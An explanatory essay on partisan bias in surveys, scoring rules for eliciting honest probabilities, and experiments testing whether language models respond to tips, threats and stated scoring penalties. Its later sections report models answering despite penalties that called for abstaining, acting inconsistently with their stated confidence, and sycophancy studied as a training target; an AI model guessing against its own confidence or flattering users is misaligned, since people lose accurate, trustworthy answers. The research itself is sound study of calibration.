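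In Bullock and colleagues' model, payment outweighs a respondent's desire to cheer for her party but doesn't change p, the probability she gives to her party's answer, whereas in congenial inference it changes p.

Malka and Adelman doubt that the paid answer predicts what people will do better than the unpaid one. In experiments by Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood, partisans read data about whether a policy had worked and then said what the data showed. Payment raised the share of correct answers about data that went against their views by an average of 4.6 percentage points. But people who read such data correctly often dismissed it as not credible, which protected their original view. Malka and Adelman argue that partisans vote out of party loyalty and treat facts as interchangeable ways to justify it.

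An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews supports this argument. They paid everyone for correct answers, but some respondents answered alone while others voted in a group that earned money only if the majority was right. The partisan gap was about 5 points among people answering alone and 13 points among those voting in groups. A single vote rarely changes an election, so real voters can also indulge their loyalties with little consequence. Even so, predicting behaviour is different from measuring belief, because someone may vote as though unemployment had risen without thinking that it had.

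To separate lying from congenial inference, researchers need evidence about how respondents reached their answers. Khanna and Sood announced the payment only after people had read the question. By then a respondent has probably formed a view, so if the money changes her answer, lying is the more likely explanation. But she may still reconsider the question, and the surprise works only once per respondent, because she will expect payment on the next question.

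Peterson and Iyengar let respondents choose which information to consult before answering. If payment makes people reason more fairly, it should make them choose less one-sided sources. It did not, which favours cheering as the explanation for the third of the partisan gap that disappeared when people were paid. The test is incomplete because payment could make people search their memories more fairly without changing which sources they read.

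### Paying for forecasts

In most experiments that pay for correct answers, respondents could look up the answers. The political scientist Matthew Graham avoided this in April and May 2025 by asking more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic figures that the government had not yet published. Dolan reports that the questions covered economic growth, unemployment and inflation, and that a randomly chosen group earned $2 for a correct prediction. By then Trump had returned to office, and the two parties' views of the economy had reversed.

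Without payment, Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats' (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). With payment, the gap was 0.38, but the decrease was not statistically significant. When Graham scored answers only by whether people expected conditions to improve, stay the same or worsen, the gap didn't change.

In Graham's manipulation checks, paid respondents spent longer on the questions and switched browser windows more often, which suggests they were looking for information. The money evidently made them try harder, so its lack of effect on bias is more informative than if they had ignored the offer. Graham also asked people to write down their thoughts before predicting, and payment made little difference to what they wrote. This is evidence against both lying and easily corrected congenial inference. He concludes that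 the gap was mostly genuine, though he accepts that the study cannot rule out small effects.

In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about inflation. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in September 2024, when Biden was president, and 1,017 in March 2025, when Trump was. Participants forecast inflation for the coming year, saw the projections of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), and forecast again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be paid for the accuracy of the first forecast, the second, both or neither. Accuracy could earn up to $10, paid a year later, while those on a flat fee received $4. The table gives the first forecasts.

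| Survey | Payment for accuracy | Democrats' mean | Republicans' mean | Democrats' median | Republicans' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | No | 2.14% | 7.26% | 2.00% | 3.00% |
| September 2024 | Yes | 0.16% | 2.37% | 1.90% | 2.00% |
| March 2025 | No | 14.90% | −1.59% | 5.00% | 1.80% |
| March 2025 | Yes | 6.32% | −0.55% | 4.00% | 2.00% |

Rholes and Wabitsch measured the gap between the parties as the average distance one party's forecasts would have to move for their distribution to match the other party's. Payment reduced this gap by 75% before the election and 66% after it.

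After the election, payment had a smaller effect on the medians than on the means. In March 2025, it reduced the gap between the median Democratic and Republican forecasts from 3.2 points to 2.0, or by less than 40%. Much of the larger effect on the means therefore came from fewer extreme forecasts. Some of those extremes were probably cheering, but others may have come from people who answered carelessly or misunderstood the question. In September 2024, Independents, who have less reason to cheer, also gave much lower forecasts when paid, averaging 3.41% instead of 8.44%.

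Payment moderated Republicans' forecasts most under Biden and Democrats' most under Trump, although the task and the payments stayed the same. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this pattern. Rholes and Wabitsch see it as a sign that people were expressing hostility to the other party's president.

They distinguish three sources of the partisan gap and expect each to respond differently to their experiment:

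- Cheap talk means reporting a forecast one does not hold because nothing depends on it. It should disappear when accuracy pays.
- Different information, for example from partisan news, produces sincere disagreement. That should survive payment, but both parties should give new information the same weight.
- Motivated reasoning makes people interpret the same information differently even when they are trying to be accurate.

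Democrats and Republicans appeared to learn differently from the Federal Reserve's projections when they were not paid. That difference largely disappeared with payment, mainly because Democrats revised their forecasts less. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the original gap to cheap talk. They attribute the rest to motivated beliefs, because it was concentrated among people who were pessimistic about the economy or whose party was out of power.

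This classification counts any bias that disappears under payment as cheap talk, even if it came from a Republican who gave an honest snap judgment and then thought harder for a dollar. The experiment can show which bias disappears when people are paid, but not whether their unpaid answers were lies.

It's unclear why the two studies disagree. Both recruited people through the online platform Prolific, within a couple of months of each other. Graham offered a small prize for correctly predicting a figure due soon, whereas Rholes and Wabitsch offered more money for coming close to a figure a year away. Rholes and Wabitsch also let respondents type in wild forecasts, which payment discouraged. The subject may matter too, since Graham found that answers about inflation were less stable than answers about growth and less reflective of people's general view of the economy.

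### The question matters as much as the money

Before running that experiment, Graham reviewed the research on expressive responding and reanalysed the raw data from 44 American studies with about 71,000 respondents. The partisan gap averaged about 19% of the answer scale when researchers made no attempt to reduce it and 14% when they did, a fall of roughly a quarter. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap by about a third, while asking for honesty or accuracy reduced it by only about 2% of the scale. List experiments revealed no expressive responding. The early payment experiments, which halved the gap, therefore found a larger effect than usual.

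The pooled data offer little support for either explanation of the part of the gap that disappears. Under both, the gap should shrink most among strong partisans, who should enjoy cheering more and reason in a more partisan way. But the attempts to reduce bias cut it by 21% among strong partisans, 27% among weak ones and 17% among people who leaned towards a party, and these differences could be due to chance. Education made no clear difference either, in contrast to Schaffner and Luks's result with the photographs.

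Evidence of expressive responding was strongest on subjects such as the economy, guns, immigration and presidents' popularity, and weakest on COVID-19 and a few others. However, 29 of the 44 studies covered only one subject, so the differences between subjects may come from differences in methods, samples or years.

Comparisons within a single study avoid some of this difficulty. *Do you really believe that?* (2024) compares stated attitudes with paid estimates of real-world data. On global warming, Republicans' and Democrats' estimates were close, with average errors of 3.25°F and 2.88°F, though their stated attitudes were far apart. On race and crime, their estimates differed in line with their attitudes. The question asked also matters. *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding* (2025) uses daily Gallup surveys to show that party loyalty affects answers about the national economy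 more than answers about personal finances.

The effect of payment can depend on whether a claim is true. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, paid people to distinguish true news from false. Across four experiments with 3,364 participants, payment reduced the partisan gap in belief by about 30%. Most of the change came from people accepting true stories unwelcome to their side, and payment had no significant effect on belief in false stories. In Stein and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar claims, by contrast, payment also made people less likely to accept false claims that suited their side.

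These participants became more accurate as they became less partisan, which fits the idea that some of them already knew the correct answers. But less partisan answers are not always more accurate. Partisans tend to classify a political statement as a fact when they agree with it and as an opinion when they don't. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* describes an experiment by Graham and Yair that let people say whether they agreed with a statement before classifying it. Their classifications became less partisan because they had stopped using the question to take sides, but they were no better at telling facts from opinions.

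## Which payment rules make it best to report what one believes?

Most experiments on the partisan gap paid people for choosing the right answer. A respondent who doesn't care about cheering for her party then does best by giving the answer she thinks is more likely. Her choice shows only which side of 50% she is on, because someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 95% sure earn the same reward for the same answer.

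One obvious way to pay people for reporting how sure they are is to pay in proportion to the probability they place on the truth. Under this linear rule, a respondent who reports a probability of q for a claim gets q dollars if the claim is true and 1 − q dollars if it is false. Suppose she believes the claim with probability 0.7. Reporting 0.7 earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = $0.58 on average, while reporting 1.0 earns her $0.70. Anyone who is more than 50% sure of an answer earns the most on average by claiming certainty, so the rule reveals only which answer they think is more likely.

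### Rewarding the exact probability

Under a proper scoring rule, reporting the probability one believes gives the best expected score. Cvitanic (2023) defines a rule as strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit that this expectation is based on the respondent's own beliefs, so someone with a badly mistaken belief still expects to score best by reporting it.

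The best-known example is the quadratic rule, or Brier rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It charges a loss equal to the squared distance between the report and what happened:

- (1 − q)² if the claim is true
- q² if the claim is false

For a respondent whose belief is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it is zero when q = p. If her belief is 0.7, she expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7, 0.25 by reporting 0.9 and 0.30 by reporting 1.0. Exaggerating always increases her expected loss, but a small exaggeration increases it very little, which becomes a problem in experiments with people.

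The logarithmic rule sets the loss at −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. It is also strictly proper, but confident errors lead to much larger losses. The same respondent expects to lose 0.61 by reporting 0.7 and 0.76 by reporting 0.9. If she reports 1.0 and the claim is false, her loss is infinite, so an experimenter who pays in money has to cap either the reports or the losses.

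### Adding a taste for the congenial answer

These results assume that the respondent cares only about her score. Suppose instead that she also enjoys putting a high probability on the answer that flatters her party. Let p be her true probability for that answer and q the one she reports. She gets pleasure worth b for each unit of reported probability, so that reporting 1 instead of 0 is worth b to her. The experimenter multiplies the quadratic loss by a stake, k. Her expected payoff is then

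bq − k[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²].

Raising q slightly adds pleasure at a rate of b and adds expected loss at a rate of 2k(q − p). She stops where the two are equal, which gives the best report:

q = p + b/(2k),

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With p = 0.7 and b = 0.2, she reports 0.80 when k = 1 and 0.72 when k = 5.

Someone who has no taste for cheering and really believes the congenial answer with probability 0.80 reports 0.80 at both stakes. The cheerleader also reports 0.80 at the low stake, but she reports 0.72 at the high stake. Raising the stake should therefore shrink an expressive bias but not a held belief. If the model were exactly right, reports at two stakes would be enough to calculate the cheerleader's belief: (5 × 0.72 − 0.80)/4 = 0.70.

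Asking for a probability also detects cheering in people whose answers cannot be changed by paying for a correct answer, such as a respondent who thinks both answers are equally likely. Under the quadratic rule with b = 0.2, she reports 0.60 at k = 1 and 0.52 at k = 5, and this drop reveals her cheering.

This illustration rests on assumptions that real respondents may not meet. It assumes that the pleasure of cheering rises steadily with the reported probability and is the same at every stake, and that the respondent understands the rule, wants the payment and doesn't mind risk. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that assuming any such preference is hard to justify for a language model. Someone with a very strong taste for cheering reports 1.0 at both stakes. With p = 0.7 and b = 4, for example, the formula gives 2.7 at k = 1 and 1.1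 at k = 5, both above the maximum possible report, so a report that stays at 100% is weak evidence of a held belief.

The most doubtful assumption is that p stays the same when the stake rises. As with payment for correct answers, a higher stake may make people think harder and change an honest belief. Their reports would then change even though they had reported what they believed all along.

### Paying people to answer only when they are sure enough

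A simpler rule asks for an answer or an abstention. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs a penalty of c points. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make people answer only when their chance of being right exceeds a confidence threshold t, the experimenter therefore sets the penalty at

c = t/(1 − t).

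A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 needs 3 points, and 0.9 needs 9. At the 0.75 threshold, someone who is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and someone who is 70% sure loses 0.2. An exam that doesn't penalise errors has a threshold of zero, so students should guess at every question.

Stein and colleagues' strictest terms set a threshold of 0.75 because the penalty for a wrong answer was three times the reward for a correct one. Bullock and colleagues created a threshold without penalizing errors, by paying for "don't know" answers. When that payment is 20% of the payment for a correct answer, it sets the same threshold as a penalty of 0.2/0.8, or a quarter of a point.

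Cheering lowers the threshold at which a respondent answers. If giving the congenial answer brings her pleasure worth a points, she answers whenever p is above t − a(1 − t), where t is the official threshold. With a = 0.3, she answers when p is above 0.675 if the official threshold is 0.75, and above 0.87 if it is 0.9. The bias is smaller when the penalty for errors is larger.

A single threshold divides people into those above it and those below it, but many thresholds together measure a probability exactly. To see how, multiply the points by 1 − t, so that each threshold becomes a bet that wins 1 − t if the claim is true and loses t if it is false. The bet is worth p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t on average. Now imagine a bet at every threshold between 0 and 1, with the respondent's reported probability q deciding which she takes:

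1. She takes every bet with t below q and declines the rest.
2. If she reports q = p, she takes exactly the bets that are worth taking.
3. If she reports more than p, she also takes the bets between p and q, and expects to lose t − p on each.
4. These losses rise evenly from 0 to q − p, so together they form a triangle with area (q − p)²/2.

Reporting a probability that is too low by the same margin loses the same amount, because it means declining good bets. The loss is half the quadratic rule's penalty, so doubling every bet makes the two equal. For a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.9, the loss is 0.02 from the bets and 0.04 under the quadratic rule. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this result, which is that every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of threshold rules.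 The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic rule gives more weight to those near 0 and 1 and therefore penalizes misplaced certainty heavily.

Economists also show people the bets directly, in a price list. Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* describes a version with 100 rows, each offering a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. Someone who thinks the event 70% likely should prefer to bet on the event when the stated chance is below 70% and to take the stated chance when it is above 70%. The experimenter then pays according to the choice in one row drawn at random, so misstating the switching point can only lead to a less attractive gamble.

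### Risk, and the pull towards 50%

A respondent who dislikes risk has a reason to move her report toward 0.5, even if she has no interest in cheering. Suppose she believes a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true, and the quadratic rule pays one dollar minus the loss. If she reports 0.7, she gets 91 cents if the claim is true and 51 cents if it is false. If she reports 0.6, she gets 84 or 64 cents. This pays slightly less on average, but a cautious person will accept that for the narrower range. If her satisfaction from the payment grows with its square root, she does best to report about 0.65.

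The pull towards the centre narrows the measured gap between the parties. If Democrats believe a claim with probability 0.7 and Republicans with probability 0.3, and everyone is cautious to this degree, the reported gap falls from 40 points to about 31. A researcher who compared this with the gap in an unpaid group, which has no money at risk, could mistake the difference for expressive responding. Larger stakes can make people even more cautious, which would narrow the gap further and again look like expressive responding.

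Hossain and Okui (2013) offered a remedy in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. The respondent reports a probability q, and the experimenter calculates the quadratic loss and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the loss is smaller than the random number, the respondent wins a fixed prize, and otherwise she gets nothing or a smaller prize. Her report affects only her chance of winning, which is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Because there is no intermediate payment for a cautious person to prefer, anyone who wants the prize should maximise her chance of winning it, which she does by reporting honestly. The table shows the chances for someone who believes an event is 80% likely.

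| Reported probability | Chance of prize if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance at a belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Their working paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), reports a test with 153 students in Japan. Each student saw how many of an urn's 100 balls were of each colour and stated the chance of drawing a particular colour, once under each rule. The root mean squared error was about 13 percentage points under the quadratic rule and 10 under the binarized rule. Under the quadratic rule, but not the binarized one, more risk-averse students distorted their reports more. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found that the binarized rule's advantage persisted when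 each person faced only one rule.

No scoring rule can ensure honest reports if the respondent has a stake in the event that the researcher cannot observe. A man who expects to lose his job in a recession values an extra dollar more if the recession comes, so he has a reason to overstate its probability as insurance. Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 proof that this problem affects every scoring rule unless the researcher knows the respondent's preferences completely. The problem is more serious for economic forecasts than for questions about the past, whose answers are already settled.

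### Does explaining the rule make people less honest?

Economists widely adopted the binarized rule, but people may not report honestly even when doing so is the best policy in theory. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule by asking people for a probability they had already been told. They told students in Pittsburgh that a computer would select a red urn with a stated chance of 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, then asked how likely it was that the urn was red. Everyone read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize. One group of 60 also had an on-screen slider that showed the chances of winning for each possible report.

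In the group that saw these numbers, 41.5% of reports differed from the chance the students had just read. In another group of 60, which faced the same rule without the numbers, only 21.7% did. When the stated chance was not 50%, the shares were 52.8% with the numbers and 20.3% without them. Among students who saw the numbers, false reports fell more often between the truth and 50% than between the truth and the nearer extreme. False reports in the other group showed no such tendency toward 50%.

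The table of winning chances suggests why some students misreported. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the likely event happens and raises it by 15 if it doesn't, which looks attractive to anyone who forgets to weight the two by their probabilities. Even with the correct weights, someone who believes the event is 80% likely lowers their overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. Several students explained afterwards that a report of 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of winning, and one said he mostly reported 50%. Risk aversion, as measured in the experiment, did not predict who misreported.

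Variations on the experiment point to the numbers as the cause:

- Students who got a calculator showing their overall chance of winning misreported 32.5% of the time, and the pull towards the centre disappeared.
- Students who learned their winning chances only after each round began at 21.7% and reached 34.2% by the last two rounds.
- Students who read a short verbal account of how the prize draw worked, without figures, misreported 24.5% of the time.

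Danz and colleagues found a similar effect for the quadratic rule. When the stated chance was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false if participants saw the numbers, compared with 25.6% if they did not.

They then showed how such distortion can erase a difference between groups. Students added up two-digit numbers and estimated their chance of ranking first among four. Men put this chance 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well when students did not see the figures, but only 4 points higher, indistinguishable from zero, when they did. Reports moved to the centre in the same way in the urn experiment, where students had nothing to boast about, so the smaller gap does not show that the incentive stopped the men from boasting. It may have done so, since nobody knows what they truly believed. A partisan gap could also shrink because reports move to the centre, without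 any change in either side's honesty about politics.

Later work has partly supported the finding. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyses the original data and confirms the pull to the centre, which checks the analysis but adds no new evidence. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews such tests and concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

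Healy and Kagel dispute how general the problem is. They had people at Ohio State University answer questions alone or in pairs. Partners discussed each question by chat, which let the researchers read their beliefs before they reported them. On a question whose answer was 60%, 97% of individuals under the binarized rule reported exactly that, compared with 92% of those who saw no figures. On a coin flip, the shares were 85% and 94%. Eight of 61 pairs under the binarized rule departed at least once from a belief they had stated in the chat, compared with three of 61 with the price list. Most errors came on hard questions, and the chats suggest that the cause was usually confusion and rarely an attempt to game the payment.

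The studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because answers of 50% and 60% can move little or not at all towards the centre. Healy and Kagel also ran a version of the Pittsburgh task online, with typed answers instead of a slider, and concluded that the interface affects the results. They recommend using the price list, explaining it in the instructions but not showing it on the decision screen.

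Their most surprising result concerns the linear rule, under which anyone more than 50% sure maximizes their expected payment by claiming certainty. On the 60% question, 90% of individuals and all the pairs reported 60% anyway. Many people apparently tell the truth when asked a plain question, whatever the rule pays. If so, honest reports under a proper rule don't show that the rule produced the honesty. But questions about urns and coins may make every method look better at getting honest reports, because nobody has a side to support.

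Researchers run many surveys of partisans online, where elaborate payments have done little for accuracy. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) found no difference in average accuracy between the binarized rule, another incentivised method and a flat fee when participants reported probabilities the experimenters had given them. The flat fee was also the quickest. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared similar methods with simply asking in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than asking without any incentive, even among people who were good with numbers.

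### Questions without an answer key

Every rule so far needs someone to determine the truth. This requirement rules out questions such as whether the economy is good, and it causes problems for rumours whose believers distrust the official account. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, instead scores answers against other people's answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) explains how it works and uses it as a training reward.

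Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score has two parts. The information score is

ln(actual share giving her answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, taken over everyone's predictions. It is positive when an answer is more common than the group expected. The prediction score is a logarithmic penalty for predicting the shares badly, which makes it best to predict honestly.

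Suppose a survey asks whether people trust the official unemployment figures. Everyone knows that the share of distrusters is either 40% or 10% and starts out thinking the two equally likely. People treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. By Bayes' rule, a distruster gives the 40% case a probability of 0.8 and predicts that 34% of people will say "distrust" (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%). Someone who trusts the figures gives it a probability of 0.4 and predicts 22%. If everyone is honest, the information scores are:

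| True share of distrusters | Average predicted share | Score for "distrust" | Score for "trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 23% | −0.83 | +0.16 |

The distruster expects 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17 points for saying "distrust" and −0.12 for saying "trust". The person who trusts the figures expects 0.02 for "trust" and −0.33 for "distrust", so each does best by answering honestly. Distrusters can earn more even though they are in the minority, because the serum rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

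The honesty result depends on several assumptions:

- All respondents start with the same expectations about how opinions are distributed, although the researcher need not know what these are.
- People with different opinions form different expectations about others, and people with the same opinion form the same ones.
- The group is large enough that no individual's answer noticeably changes the shares.
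- Respondents want a high score and expect the others to answer honestly.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that answering honestly can still earn more when part of the group is sycophantic, provided that honest and sycophantic answering can be separated.

These assumptions are less plausible for partisans. A Republican and a Democrat who both distrust the unemployment figures may have very different ideas of how many people agree with them, because they know different people and follow different news. If each side also expects the other to give answers that favor its own party regardless of belief, its predictions describe what people will say instead of what they think. Because the serum's scores don't depend on the facts, a false belief that people sincerely hold can score as well as a true one.

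## Do language models respond to a reward described in the prompt?

Every payment rule in the human experiments assumes that the respondent wants the prize. Experimenters can usually assume this because nearly everyone prefers more money to less and participants have reason to expect payment. Yamin and colleagues doubt that this carries over to language models. Designing an incentive for a model requires assuming how strongly it prefers one outcome to another (its utility), and they consider any specific assumption hard to justify. They also think it is hard to make an incentive credible in a simulated task.

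A payoff described in the prompt is only more text to the model, but it could still work as an accuracy incentive. A model trained to follow instructions might apply a scoring rule without wanting a high score. For a test of bias, the reason the model responds matters less than whether the described payoff gives accuracy more weight in its choice of answer. If it doesn't, a bias that persists under the payoff is not evidence that the model believes the biased answer.

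### Appeals, tips and scoring rules

An accuracy appeal might lead the model to reason longer, or to stop playing along with a user's opinion. But the appeal includes no trade-off, so we can't use it to predict which answers should change or by how much.

A promised tip rewards a correct answer, but a wrong answer and no answer both earn nothing, so a respondent who wanted the tip would guess rather than abstain. The tip could also raise accuracy if the model has ability it isn't already using.

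A scoring rule in the prompt states the points for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These points determine the exact confidence threshold above which a model that follows the rule should answer rather than abstain. Researchers can change the penalty for wrong answers and see whether the model's decisions change with it. They cannot do this with an appeal, which assigns no points.

### Tipping a model a trillion dollars

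Users have long traded advice about bribing or threatening chatbots, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when threatened. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested bribes and threats on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. People with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65% on GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of nine prompts.

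One of the nine prompts was a plain baseline, and two promised a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars for a correct answer. The rest included threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, and a forwarded email warning that the model would be shut down unless it was right in all 100 trials.

Comparing each of eight prompts with the baseline in five models gives 40 comparisons per benchmark. Only 5 were statistically significant on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro, and chance alone would produce about two on each. Some of the significant effects were negative. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that the question was very important to the user's career lowered its accuracy on GPQA by 4 percentage points. Both Gemini models scored lower on MMLU-Pro with the email prompt because they replied to the email instead of answering the question.

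The largest gain was nearly 10 points on MMLU-Pro, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt told the model that it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would earn a billion dollars for good work. It also called the model an expert and said its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the money.

Some prompts appeared to raise accuracy on single questions by up to 36 points or lower it by up to 35. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt. Many of these differences may be noise. If each one compares 25 attempts with another 25, a question the model gets right half the time will show a gap of at least 36 points by chance in 1% to 2% of comparisons. There were more than 1,500 comparisons per model on GPQA alone.

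These results cast doubt on whether offering a tip makes a model try harder, at least for models of that generation. They are less informative about bias, because physics questions have no sides to support. A prompt could in principle reduce a slant without raising a benchmark score, as payment did for the partisans on Mechanical Turk.

### Announcing a score for probabilities

Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of stating a scoring rule in prompts about medical diagnosis. They described patients to four models and asked for the probability of a condition, such as structural heart disease or diabetes. In a second version of the prompt, they also told the model that squared error would determine the score and asked for its best estimate. They used 200 cases from each of four medical datasets and repeated each question five times.

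A model's probabilities vary between runs of the same prompt, so the researchers compared this variation with the effect of announcing the score. The table gives averages over the four datasets, in percentage points.

| Model | Spread across repeats of the plain prompt | Typical difference between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9 | 7 |
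| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 22 |

For three of the four models, announcing the score changed the probabilities no more than asking again did. Llama's answers changed about twice as much as repetition would explain, and about six times as much on the diabetes cases.

The first three models may have kept their answers because they ignored the score or because they were already reporting honest probabilities. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so hearing about it gives an honest model no reason to change its answer. Llama's answers may have shifted because it was misreporting before, or simply because it is sensitive to any extra sentence. The figures measure how far its probabilities moved, but not whether they moved towards the truth.

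A rule that rewards exaggeration would be more revealing. Under absolute error, the loss is the distance between the report and what happened, so claiming certainty improves the expected score, as it does under the linear rule. A model that follows the stated score should therefore give more extreme probabilities under absolute error than under squared error, while a model that ignores it should give the same probabilities under both. Yamin and colleagues include a prompt with absolute error in their appendix, so the comparison requires changing only a few words.

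### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Abstention offers a simpler test, because a higher penalty for errors should make even an honest respondent decline more questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, called RiskEval, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and an error lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty setting. The confidence needed to justify answering therefore rose from 9% at the lowest penalty to 99% at the highest. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on three benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to HLE, a set of extremely hard academic questions.

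The models' rate of abstention hardly changed with the penalty for a wrong answer. Even when the penalty was high enough that they should have declined most questions, they answered almost all of them. Their stated confidence did not change either, but this was appropriate because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is true.

The models often had the information they needed to decide when to answer. On HLE, GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51%. At penalties of 10 points or more, where it should have answered only when at least 91% sure, its decisions agreed with its stated confidence on only 19% of questions. Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, this raised the model's score from −0.69 to almost zero, the score for declining every question. Gemini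 3 Flash's score rose only from −0.52 to −0.17, because its average confidence was 89% and many of its wrong answers passed the threshold.

The researchers added an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, in case the models had not realised they were supposed to, but it made almost no difference. They acknowledge that stated confidence may be a poor measure of whatever probability governs a model's decisions. But a model with any fixed set of probabilities should decline more questions as the threshold rises from 9% to 99%, unless it is almost certain of everything.

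### Models that did respond

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that models make up answers partly because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. It proposes that test questions state how errors and abstentions are scored, so that a model can guess when guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, and decline otherwise.

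Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They offered a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, with t set at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. At t = 0 the prompt told the model never to abstain. These rewards create the same confidence thresholds for answering as penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. They chose to reward abstaining because that is easier to understand than a penalty.

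The models abstained more as t rose, but not enough. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by declining every question. They seem either to have used the threshold but badly overestimated how often they were right, or to have applied it only loosely.

Part of the rise in abstention could come from the change in instructions. Going from t = 0 to t = 0.5 removes an order never to abstain and makes abstention a legitimate reply, which could increase abstention even if the number itself had no effect. An experiment needs to separate the effect of the penalty for a wrong answer from the effect of being allowed not to answer.

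### The price or the option?

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the two independently. The main tests used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The questions were short and factual, like pub quiz questions.

Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording for the threshold, which begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and then gives the credit for abstaining. Half of the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions on which models abstained in three of the comparisons Moon reports.

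| Model | "I abstain" line | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 small checkpoints | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of 12 small checkpoints | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | No | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

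At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised average abstention in the small checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

Abstention rose from 4% with a plain prompt to about 90% with a prompt that contained both the rule and the line, but the models would have reacted almost identically to a rule with a different number in it. A researcher who compared only those two prompts would have missed this and might have concluded that the models were obeying the rule.

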